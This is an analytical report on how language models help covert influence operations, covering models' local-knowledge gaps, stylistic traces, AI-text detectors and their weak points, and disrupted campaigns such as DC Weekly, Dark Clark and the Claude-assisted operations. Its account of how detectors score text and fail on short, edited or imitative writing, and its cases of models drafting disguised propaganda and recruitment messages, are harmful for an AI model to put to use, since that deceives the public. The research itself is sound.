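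Americans are probably among the easiest people for a model to imitate, since so much has been written about the United States, but models' knowledge of individual counties and neighbourhoods is more limited. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on questions about 526 US counties, using local news, Reddit discussions and official statistics. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest on the non-numerical questions, at 56.8%, up from 52.5% without search. Search lowered GPT-4.1's score from 47.0% to 35.6%. Many residents would probably struggle with these questions too, but the study did not test any.

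Restaurants are a fairer test, because residents do know where they eat. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities. On average, 31.1% of the names matched no real restaurant in the area. The newer GPT-6 Luna did better than GPT-4o mini, but 24.3% of its recommendations were still invented. Giving it web search reduced that share significantly in only two of the five cities. When the researchers supplied a list of 100 real restaurants to choose from, almost no invented names remained.

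An operator can therefore close this gap by giving the model reliable local information. But somebody has to realise the model needs that information and then find it, as the Internet Research Agency's managers did when they circulated lists of American holidays.

The gaps in a model's knowledge may also differ from those of a human outsider. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open models quiz questions written for people. All 30 correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly identified what appears on the pin worn by Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. In a small comparison, people did gradually worse as questions on a topic got harder, while the models, on their weak topics, did about as badly on easy questions as on hard ones. A persona that relies on such a model might therefore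 get an obscure date right but miss something that is common knowledge among local teenagers.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A model may also answer a question about a culture correctly but get the same fact wrong when it writes freely. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 people from 71 regions of India to check 540 stories that six models had set in cultures these readers knew. They found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories. In an earlier round, one participant objected to a story that presented khakhra, a Gujarati snack usually sold ready to eat, as a freshly cooked breakfast.

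The researchers then asked the models direct questions based on the mistakes. The models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the mistakes in the stories. The 88% figure does not apply to social media posts, which are much shorter than stories and give a model fewer chances to make mistakes. The readers also marked clichés and lapses in logic, which would not necessarily make anyone doubt where an author lived.

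### Why operators may still make mistakes

No published experiment appears to have tested whether outsiders who use a model make fewer cultural missteps when they pose as locals, so the rest of this section is argument rather than experimental findings.

Even with a perfect text generator, the operator still decides who the persona is, what it talks about and when it posts. An operator who believes Ohio votes on a Sunday will ask for a post about Sunday's election. A current model would almost certainly give the right day if asked, but an operator who feels sure has no reason to check. The Havana address on Secondary Infektion's "African American" website was a mistake of the same kind. A cheerful post about a school game will also look odd if the town is mourning a pupil who died that morning.

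The operator may also fail to notice when the model is wrong. A resident would spot an invented restaurant immediately, but an outsider has to check it or trust it, and the model often gives little warning. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 difficult questions about local culture in 11 languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 67.9% correct. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 43.2% of the questions wrongly and declined only 1.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered 21.7% wrongly and declined 38.8%, so an operator using it would have received more warnings.

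Small error rates add up over the life of a persona. If each local detail has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 of 20 details right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per detail, it rises to about 82%. Real errors tend to cluster in subjects the model knows poorly, which makes a flawless run somewhat more likely than it would be if errors were independent.

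There are also good reasons to expect fewer missteps. A model may flag the Sunday mistake without being prompted, and an operator can have a second model check every draft. These checks would probably catch most errors about national American subjects, but they seem less likely to work for small towns, very recent events and languages with little text online.

Readers also have to know enough to notice a misstep before it exposes anyone. If most of the supposed Ohio parent's followers live in Florida, they will recognise an impossible football score but probably won't notice that the restaurant where the team celebrated does not exist.

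## The new traces that models leave

A model that corrects the Ohio bus driver's post may also make it sound like a chatbot. Asked to improve the sentence about noodles, it might return something like this invented version:

> Ohio deserves leaders who tell the truth. This Sunday, let's make our voices heard and vote for real change.

The missing article and the Russian idiom are gone, but the new text is smooth, upbeat and rather empty, and people who read a lot of chatbot writing might recognise the style. Model traces are features like these that a model leaves in text it wrote or edited.

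A test on letters to an American dermatology journal shows how editing by a language model adds traces. In *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) describe how their team had ChatGPT polish published letters solely for readability. The letters were by authors in the United States and three Asian countries. According to Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, detection software had classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human. After polishing, it flagged 75% to 85% as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background, but with high confidence for only 15% to 25%.

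A lighter edit probably adds fewer model traces, because it changes fewer words. But in the editing experiment of May 2026, light edits left most first-language traces in place. An operator may therefore have to accept more of one kind of trace to remove the other. Neither test measured both kinds in the same texts, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

### What model writing looks like

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked experienced readers to explain how they decided whether a person or a model had written an article. The table shows how often their explanations mentioned the most common clues.

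| Clue | Share of explanations | Typical of models |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overuse of words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only… but also", and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Almost no mistakes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing with few surprises or jokes |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds like the article itself |
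| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation |

Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An investigator using the older grammar clue might suspect a foreign writer if the bus driver's post were missing an article, but these readers would take the same mistake as a sign that a person wrote it.

Different models also have different habits. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same requests to five chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 11,000 responses from each, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

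Word choice accounted for much of this. With punctuation removed and the words in random order, a classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Formatting alone, such as headings and bullet points, gave 73.1%. Social media posts are usually short and rarely have headings, but limits on length and formatting reduced accuracy only slightly in a similar test with four smaller models. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the responses had to stay under 100 words, and to 91.4% when they had to be in plain text.

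An investigator would have a harder task than the classifier, which only had to pick which of five models had written the whole of each response. An operator might use any model and might start from a human draft. When Sun and colleagues left Grok, xAI's model, out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. It defaulted to "ChatGPT" much as GPT-4o defaulted to "Spanish" in the essay experiment. Closely related models were also harder to tell apart. Accuracy on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

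### How a detector produces a score

An AI-text detector has to separate model writing from human writing, whichever model was involved. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They take the word probabilities that a language model assigns, as in the method for inferring a first language, and combine them into a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + …] ÷ N)

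Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words in a text. Suppose a four-word post has word probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity is about 2.8. If the last word had a probability of 0.01 instead, perplexity would rise to about 6.3. Models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity is some evidence that a model wrote the text.

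Other detectors are classifiers trained like the software that infers a writer's first language, but on examples labelled "human" and "AI". Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai as such classifiers. Another commercial detector, GPTZero, relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text.

Each method gives a text a score and flags it as AI-written if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors with the same threshold on more than 100,000 manuscripts from before ChatGPT, all by non-native writers. One detector flagged almost none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. Park and colleagues warn that other thresholds would have given different rates, so the figures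 are not a fair ranking of the detectors, but they do show that a score means little until someone has tested the detector on similar human writing.

The best commercial detectors are far more reliable. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with an open-source detector. Pangram's error rates were close to zero, while the open-source detector wrongly labeled up to 78% of human texts as AI-written.

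Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. The AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models wrote from a simple request, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. Rewriting a model's text further also makes it harder to detect.

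Even a good AI-text detector gives an investigator little to check. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that plagiarism software can cite evidence of what it detects, whereas these detectors return only a label and a probability.

### Social media posts and human readers

Most influence operations write posts much shorter than 500 words. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones, and it was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform, compared with 50% for guessing.

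Tone was the most consistent sign that a reply came from a model. A measure of toxicity was among the most useful clues for nearly every model, and the models' replies also differed from human ones in positive emotion, affection and optimism. On X, the models used hashtags and emoji differently from people. After Pagan and colleagues adjusted the models to resemble the users more closely, many of these differences shrank, but the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time. A larger version of Meta's Llama was no more convincing than the small one. Versions trained to follow instructions were generally easier to detect than versions without that training, which suggests that some of the recognisable style comes from training a model to be an assistant.

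If the classifier's 80% accuracy was the same for human and model replies, a flag multiplies the odds that a model wrote the reply by only 4 (80 ÷ 20). The classifier had also trained on replies by the same model on the same platform, an advantage that a platform would often lack.

Ordinary readers are much worse at recognising AI-written election disinformation. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,340 people in Britain in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Each person saw account biographies, posts, replies and the openings of news articles about a fictitious election story. One of 13 models wrote half of them and people wrote the other half, and participants had to say which were which.

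For nine of the 13 models, readers judged the items to be human more than half the time. Llama 3 had the highest rate at 62%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. Readers judged these two models' items to be human more often than items written by people, so they could not correctly tell the two apart. A rate above 50% would not show this by itself, because readers might have judged nearly all the human-written items to be human.

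Items about a changed date for local elections, which only Londoners judged, were somewhat less convincing. They averaged 44% across all the models, compared with 48% for items about a member of parliament that were also written from a right-wing perspective. This might reflect gaps in the models' local knowledge, but the difference is small and the two groups of readers differed.

Russell and colleagues got very different results from a few experienced readers. They tested people on 300 English articles of under 1,000 words, half written by humans and half by AI. Five people who often used language models for writing judged all 300, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. On the first 60 articles, these readers individually caught 92.7% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones. Four people with little or no experience of using models for writing caught 56.7%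 and wrongly flagged about 52%, which is hardly better than chance.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Text | Who or what judged it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Chatbot responses | Classifier choosing among five models | 97.1% correct |
| Pagan and colleagues | One-sentence replies | Classifier trained for the task | At least 85% correct; 70–80% after adjustment of the models |
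| Russell and colleagues | Articles | Five frequent users of models | One error in 300 by majority vote |
| Williams and colleagues | Short election items | 2,340 British readers | Best model passed as human 62% of the time |

Length explains part of the gap. An article gives a model many chances to use a word it favours or name someone Emily, while a one-line reply may contain neither. For 11 of the 13 models in the election study, posts or replies were the most convincing kind of item. Chicago Booth, the business school, reports that software also has trouble with short text, as all three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

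Readers' experience seems to matter at least as much as the amount of text. Inexperienced readers of the articles did about as badly as the participants in the election study, although they had far more text. They treated any fancy word as suspicious, while the experienced readers knew which words models overuse. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more correctly than models, when the opposite is true.

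But experience with one model may not help readers recognise the writing of the next. One of the five experienced readers caught most of the articles by GPT-4o and all of those by Claude, but only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro. That reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. In the election study, newer models generally passed as human more often than older ones. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither shows how well people recognise the writing of current ones.

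Genre and language change the results too. Among the passages that imitated an author in Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific writing but only 1% of the fiction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a later version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 web pages used as human controls. It caught about 71% of a set of machine-written texts in languages other than English. An operation writing in Arabic or Polish may therefore be harder to detect this way than one writing in English.

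Nearly all these tests used text that a model had written in full. An operator who writes a draft and has a model correct it produces a mixture of human and model writing, which is harder to judge. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes earlier findings that detectors do poorly when passages are short or people have edited the AI's sentences.

Some detectors have a separate "mixed" label for such texts, but it is less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT, so any flag was an error. Both detectors made very few errors when only "AI" verdicts counted, but GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted.

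### Detectors and non-native writers

Detectors first became controversial for wrongly flagging writing by people who had learned English as a second language as AI-written. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of academic English. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of them, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89.

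The likely cause was low perplexity, which means that the text is predictable. Learners often have a smaller vocabulary and choose common words. When Liang and colleagues used ChatGPT to give the essays a richer vocabulary, the average rate fell to about 12%. AI editing made these essays look more human, the opposite of what happened to the dermatology letters. The studies used different detectors, which may explain the contrast. Most of those in the 2023 study relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

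Later detectors have done better on the same essays, though not equally well.

| Detector | TOEFL essays flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven, 2023 | 61.2% | Liang and colleagues |
| GPTZero, after an update in October 2023 | 7.7% | Pangram, a competitor |
| Pangram, 2024 | 0% | Pangram itself |
| Plagramme, a commercial detector, 2026 | 23.1% | Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language* |

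The two middle rows come from Pangram's own *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). It attributes the zero to the composition of the training data and also gives a false-positive rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. Plagramme flagged none of the American essays, so a large gap remained in at least one recent product. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) also found that errors by three popular detectors fell disproportionately on non-native authors.

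The bias depends on the language as well as the detector. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against learners of Czech, whose essays were less predictable than those of native speakers. A small vocabulary lowers perplexity, but spelling and grammatical errors raise it because they produce improbable words. Czech has many word endings that learners can get wrong, and in these essays the errors raised perplexity more than the simple vocabulary lowered it.

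Correcting a learner's errors does not have a consistent effect on detection either. Professional human editors had also revised the manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested. After this editing, the share flagged by one detector fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while the share flagged by another rose from 19.9% to 27.3%. These detectors were responding partly to how polished the text was, regardless of who had edited it.

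According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. This is a particular concern for social media posts, most of which are shorter than that.

### Why a model trace does not reveal a country

A model trace contradicts very little of what an account normally claims. Unlike a missing "the" or "a", it is not evidence that the writer grew up speaking another language. A retired bus driver in Ohio can use ChatGPT as easily as an operator in St Petersburg, and many honest people now use models for job applications, essays and ordinary messages.

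Suppose 80% of posts by Russian operators have model traces, and so do 80% of posts by Chinese operators. Finding a trace multiplies the odds of Russia over China by the likelihood ratio, 80 ÷ 80, or 1, so the investigator learns nothing about the country. Even if the Chinese figure were 60%, the ratio would be about 1.3. By comparison, GPT-4o's guess at a writer's first language multiplied the odds by about 64 for essays in their original form.

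Identifying the particular model would help only slightly. People anywhere can download versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, so text in either model's style is only weak evidence that it came from China. Models can also pick up one another's style. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, from Meta and Google, on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A text that resembles ChatGPT's writing may therefore come from another company's model.

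Operators sometimes leave stronger evidence by mistakenly posting a model's refusal message. The message shows that a model was involved, but not where the operator lives.

Treating model traces as suspicious could harm honest non-native writers, as treating bad grammar as suspicious could, because they have an especially good reason to use a model. For example, a Russian immigrant in Ohio who uses a chatbot to add a missing "the" might avoid being flagged by a grammar test but be flagged for using the chatbot. *When Your Writing Looks Like AI Because You Learned English Second* (Kapadia, 2026) describes an analysis of more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024, which estimated that AI-assisted writing grew by about 400% in non-English-speaking countries and 183% in English-speaking ones.

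## What operations caught using models reveal

Experiments can measure how a model changes a text, but not how carefully operators use the model or whether anyone reads what they post. AI companies have some evidence on both, because they can see what their users ask for and sometimes find the same text published online.

### Five operations in 2024

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes an early set of cases, five operations that the company had disrupted in three months: Bad Grammar and Doppelganger from Russia, Spamouflage from China, the International Union of Virtual Media from Iran, and a commercial operation by the Israeli company STOIC.

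According to OpenAI, all five operations produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. This is field evidence that models remove linguistic tells. But OpenAI published no error counts, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvement was. It also compared the operators' output only with what they could have written unaided, not with the hired writers' work and copied text that earlier operations used.

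Better language did not bring readers. OpenAI rated none of the five operations above 2 on the six-step Breakout Scale. Some networks had a model write replies to their own posts, which made the accounts look popular without attracting anyone. Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, said that AI gave operators more text and better translations, but that they still struggled to put their content in front of people in a way that seemed credible (Michigan Public, 2024).

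None of the five operations relied on a model for everything. They mixed its output with text they had written themselves and memes they had copied, so traces of the writers' first language could survive in any text the model had not edited.

Some operators also posted the model's refusals to write what they had asked for. Even a grammatically perfect refusal exposes an account, because a real person sharing a political opinion would not post a chatbot's apology. It also suggests that nobody checked the text before it was posted, either because posting was automated or because the operator could not read English well. The operators who most need a model's help with English may therefore be the least able to catch its mistakes.

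### Bad Grammar

One of the five operations used a model and still posted bad English. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes a network linked to individuals from Russia that posted comments on Telegram. The operators used OpenAI's models to fix code apparently meant to automate posting. They then generated replies to particular posts and published them through at least a dozen accounts.

The English comments came from personas posing as Americans of different backgrounds on both sides of politics. They discussed immigration, economic hardship and the day's news, often to argue that the United States should stop supporting Ukraine. Sometimes two personas argued opposite positions under the same post. The Russian comments accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West. After the March 2024 terrorist attack in Moscow, for which police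 detained four Tajik nationals, a new group of accounts called for unity between Tajiks and Russians.

Very few of the comments received likes or replies. They were usually a minority of the replies to a post, so they did not drown out other opinions. One of the network's three favourite channels posed as a conservative American veteran, but Meta had already reported that it was run from Iran. The network seems to have exchanged private messages with a cryptocurrency scammer. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 1, the lowest.

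OpenAI named the network partly for its repeated ungrammatical English but did not explain why an operation with a language model posted it. The operators may have written some comments themselves or altered the model's output. A model asked to imitate an ordinary person online may also produce mistakes as part of the imitation. An investigator therefore cannot assume that every operator with access to a model will publish error-free text.

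Poor grammar was probably not the main reason the network failed. OpenAI describes low engagement across all the network's comments, including those in Russian, which the operators presumably wrote or checked in their own language. Better English also would not have reduced the number of other replies competing for attention under the same post.

### A Russian-backed site before and after it adopted a model

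The OpenAI cases include no record of what the same operators achieved before they used a model. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found such a record for DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and was part of an operation with ties to Russia. They analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

Until 20 September, DC Weekly copied stories almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and Russia's RT, and replaced the outlet's name with its own. It then began using a model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. A small number of articles contained notes from the model that revealed the change. One note named OpenAI's GPT-3, and others described the slant the operators had requested, such as cynicism about NATO.

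**Volume.** Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had slumped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the period before the slump as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. They could not rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time.

**Breadth.** Software estimated what share of each article concerned each of 28 topics. The researchers then calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread across topics:

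H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the first topic, and so on. An article about a single topic scores 0. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, that is roughly the difference between a 92–8 and an 84–16 split in an article with only two topics.

This average measures how mixed the individual articles were, which is not quite the same as how many subjects the site covered. A site with one article purely about guns and another purely about crime would score 0 despite covering two subjects. The change in sources is clearer evidence of breadth. Before September, the operators needed stories that were already in English and had the right slant. With a model, they could add the slant to a mainstream story or translate a Russian one.

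The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed by roughly one point on a 100-point scale between the two periods.

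The model's uplift ratio was about 2.4 for output and about 1 for persuasion, compared with earlier articles that the operation had copied from professional outlets. Those articles probably contained few second-language errors for the model to remove, so the study does not estimate how much a model helps operators who had been writing their own awkward English.

After DC Weekly switched to rewriting articles with a language model, researchers could no longer find the originals by pasting its sentences into a search engine. Wack and colleagues could still match many of the stories to their originals because the site published them on the same day with the same facts, quotations and pictures.

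The rewritten news mostly served to make the site look genuine. The operation's best-known success was an invented story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated the story on social media, as did members of the US Congress. The operation also spread its claims through media outlets in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. A fuller news page may have made the yacht story more believable, but the story's reach depended on people and outlets willing to repeat it.

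The ability to produce articles easily may matter more after an operation is exposed. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed DC Weekly's Russian connection in December 2023, and within months several very similar sites appeared, named after other American cities.

### More output, but clumsy work

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) were much less impressed with the quality of such work in *Cheap Tricks*, a broader review for Graphika that covered nine operations. They found that AI had increased the operations' speed and scale, but the content remained poor, with bad grammar, broken text, stiff artificial presenters and websites built from generic templates. They concluded that the predictions of more sophisticated and convincing campaigns, which Goldstein and colleagues had helped to make in 2023, were largely overstated.

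Several of the cases show how an operation can gain fluent text and still look false:

- CopyCop, a Russian operation with methods much like DC Weekly's, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Some of its articles and headlines contained instructions to the model that nobody had deleted.
- Falsos Amigos, a network very likely located in China, used 11 websites to republish articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in several languages. The summaries were flowery and full of emoji, and some pictures still had CGTN's logo on them.
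- Spamouflage used AI to create American personas, but the scripts of its videos still contained grammatical errors.
- Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, accumulated 120 million views. Some of its videos had no comments, however, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

An operation's reach is hard to judge even with these details. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, but the French government's agency for foreign digital interference considered the operation's visibility very high. Both can be true if people see a story through someone other than the account that first posted it.

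The finding of poor quality does not necessarily conflict with the DC Weekly survey, because an operation can publish persuasive articles and still make mistakes that an investigator notices. Wack and colleagues asked ordinary readers about the text of individual articles. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, who are professional investigators, judged whole operations, including their videos, logos and websites.

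Selection may also explain some of the difference. *Cheap Tricks* covers well-documented operations, and an operation is easier to document when it leaves its instructions in a headline.

### Tells in text that the model did not write

A case from August 2026 comes closest to a field test of whether models remove traces of a writer's first language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for English social media posts, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

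OpenAI points to Russian traces elsewhere in the operation, but to none in the posts that ChatGPT wrote. An article on the institute's website called Germany's traffic-light coalition, named after its parties' colours, the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and OpenAI concluded that the article was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language. A linked Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

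The website's text did not come from OpenAI's models, so the operators did not use them to correct the two phrases, though they could have. One untranslated word on a website can expose an operation even when the many posts linking to it are clean, so exposure may depend more on an operation's least edited text than on its average post.

The institute had other weaknesses that correcting its grammar would not have fixed. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited an article on migration to Kate Howell and used her photograph. It presented her as an expert on the subject, but she is an Australian professor of food chemistry.

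OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category 3. Typical posts received few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The channels published in several languages, so translation may have helped, though OpenAI reports no evidence that separates the effect of the writing from that of the channels' subject matter or promotion.

### Nine operations that used Claude

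The following month, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers a larger and more varied set of nine influence cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The ratings below are Anthropic's, but the last column is an inference from the details it published.

| Operation | Rating | What the model contributed | What best explains the reach |
|---|---|---|---|
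| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | 4 | Scripts and posts in the style of a local journalist | Daily broadcasts on an established FM station |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 2 | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little reach beyond the network itself |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, built by a Turkish company | 2 | Software, rewritten news and false dossiers | About 1,000 fake accounts, with no sign of real uptake |
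| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | None given | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | The outlets' existing audiences |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | 3 | Plans, manuals and content in six languages | Sympathetic channels on Iranian platforms |
| Fake news for supporters of a Bangladeshi party | 3 | Simple Bengali stories in large batches | Videos on several platforms |
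| Operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | 2 | Imitation of a real activist's writing | The group's own broadcasters and accounts |
| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Batches of 50 posts that looked spontaneous | No reach beyond one platform |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 | Briefs, false human rights reports and testimony | About 300 paid-for accounts |

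The contrast between the French agency and the radio campaign is the most informative. The agency, LKM Company, had about 70 news sites, 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. Its model could write for readers on six continents. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people, so fluent language and volume were not enough to engage them. But the network might have found more readers if Anthropic had not disrupted it early.

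The radio campaign used fewer languages but had a much better way to reach people. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into material that looked like a local journalist's work. The material aired on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded in 2017. Claude may well have removed traces of the operator's Russian. But the station also employed local staff, so it did not depend on a model for natural local language. The operator used Claude to score the staff's articles.

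Some of the operators did not need a model to avoid sounding foreign. Anthropic believes that the Kenyan operator was local, and the person behind the Bangladeshi campaign lived in the country and wrote for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Both used a model to produce more text than one person could write.

Several operators were more worried about sounding like a machine. They asked Claude to make text seem natural and remove signs of automated writing. Anthropic does not report how well this worked, but the requests show that some operators already see traces of model writing as a risk, much as the Burke Institute's operators saw Russian traces.

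The clearest example of a model replacing a native speaker comes from Anthropic's cases on surveillance. A China-based operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to armed Uyghur groups. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies during the conversation and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked the dialect and military terms. Anthropic considered the outreach credible. It does not report whether any Syrian became suspicious, and a model checking its own dialect may miss its own mistakes. Still, the operator kept up a conversation in Arabic for several days, which would previously have required an interpreter or a recruiter who spoke the language.

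Anthropic relied on leads other than bad writing in the cases where it explains how it found an operation. The Central African investigation began with a tip from researchers who track Wagner, and the Kenyan one with a tip from OpenAI. The French agency's sites shared hosting and published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed two operations that reached further than any it had described in 2024. It named them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, the company rated Dark Clark 5 and Bogus Bylines 4, while few operations it tracks rate above 2.

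Dark Clark was a Russian operation aimed at Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. They used the invented persona Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct local researchers. The evidence suggests that the researchers did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research.

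Like the unwitting freelancers at Peace Data, these local employees needed little help from a model to sound authentic. ChatGPT was probably more useful to their managers, who prompted it in Russian and used it to translate and edit material and to report to their superiors.

The high rating seems to rest mainly on the operation's fakes, not the centre's research. The operators spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used the model to write audio scripts and create fake leaked documents.

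Natural Spanish plausibly mattered in these fakes, because a Bolivian listener would probably notice an odd phrase from a supposed Bolivian employee. The timing mattered too, because a rumour about water can spread quickly during unrest, and an official denial brings the rumour to people who had not heard it.

Fluent language may have helped the operators most in Peru, where they posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools. The emails contained instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Clumsy Spanish could have made a head teacher question such an email. The operators claimed in their reports that some schools complied and sent photographs. Lautman notes that they sometimes exaggerated in those reports, but OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events appeared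 in Peruvian and Polish media and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one. A human translator could have written the same email, so the model's advantage may have been mostly speed and secrecy.

Bogus Bylines, an operation from Iran, used seven invented journalists to offer articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published under their names between July 2025 and October 2026 in roughly a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized publications on international affairs, though one had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors.

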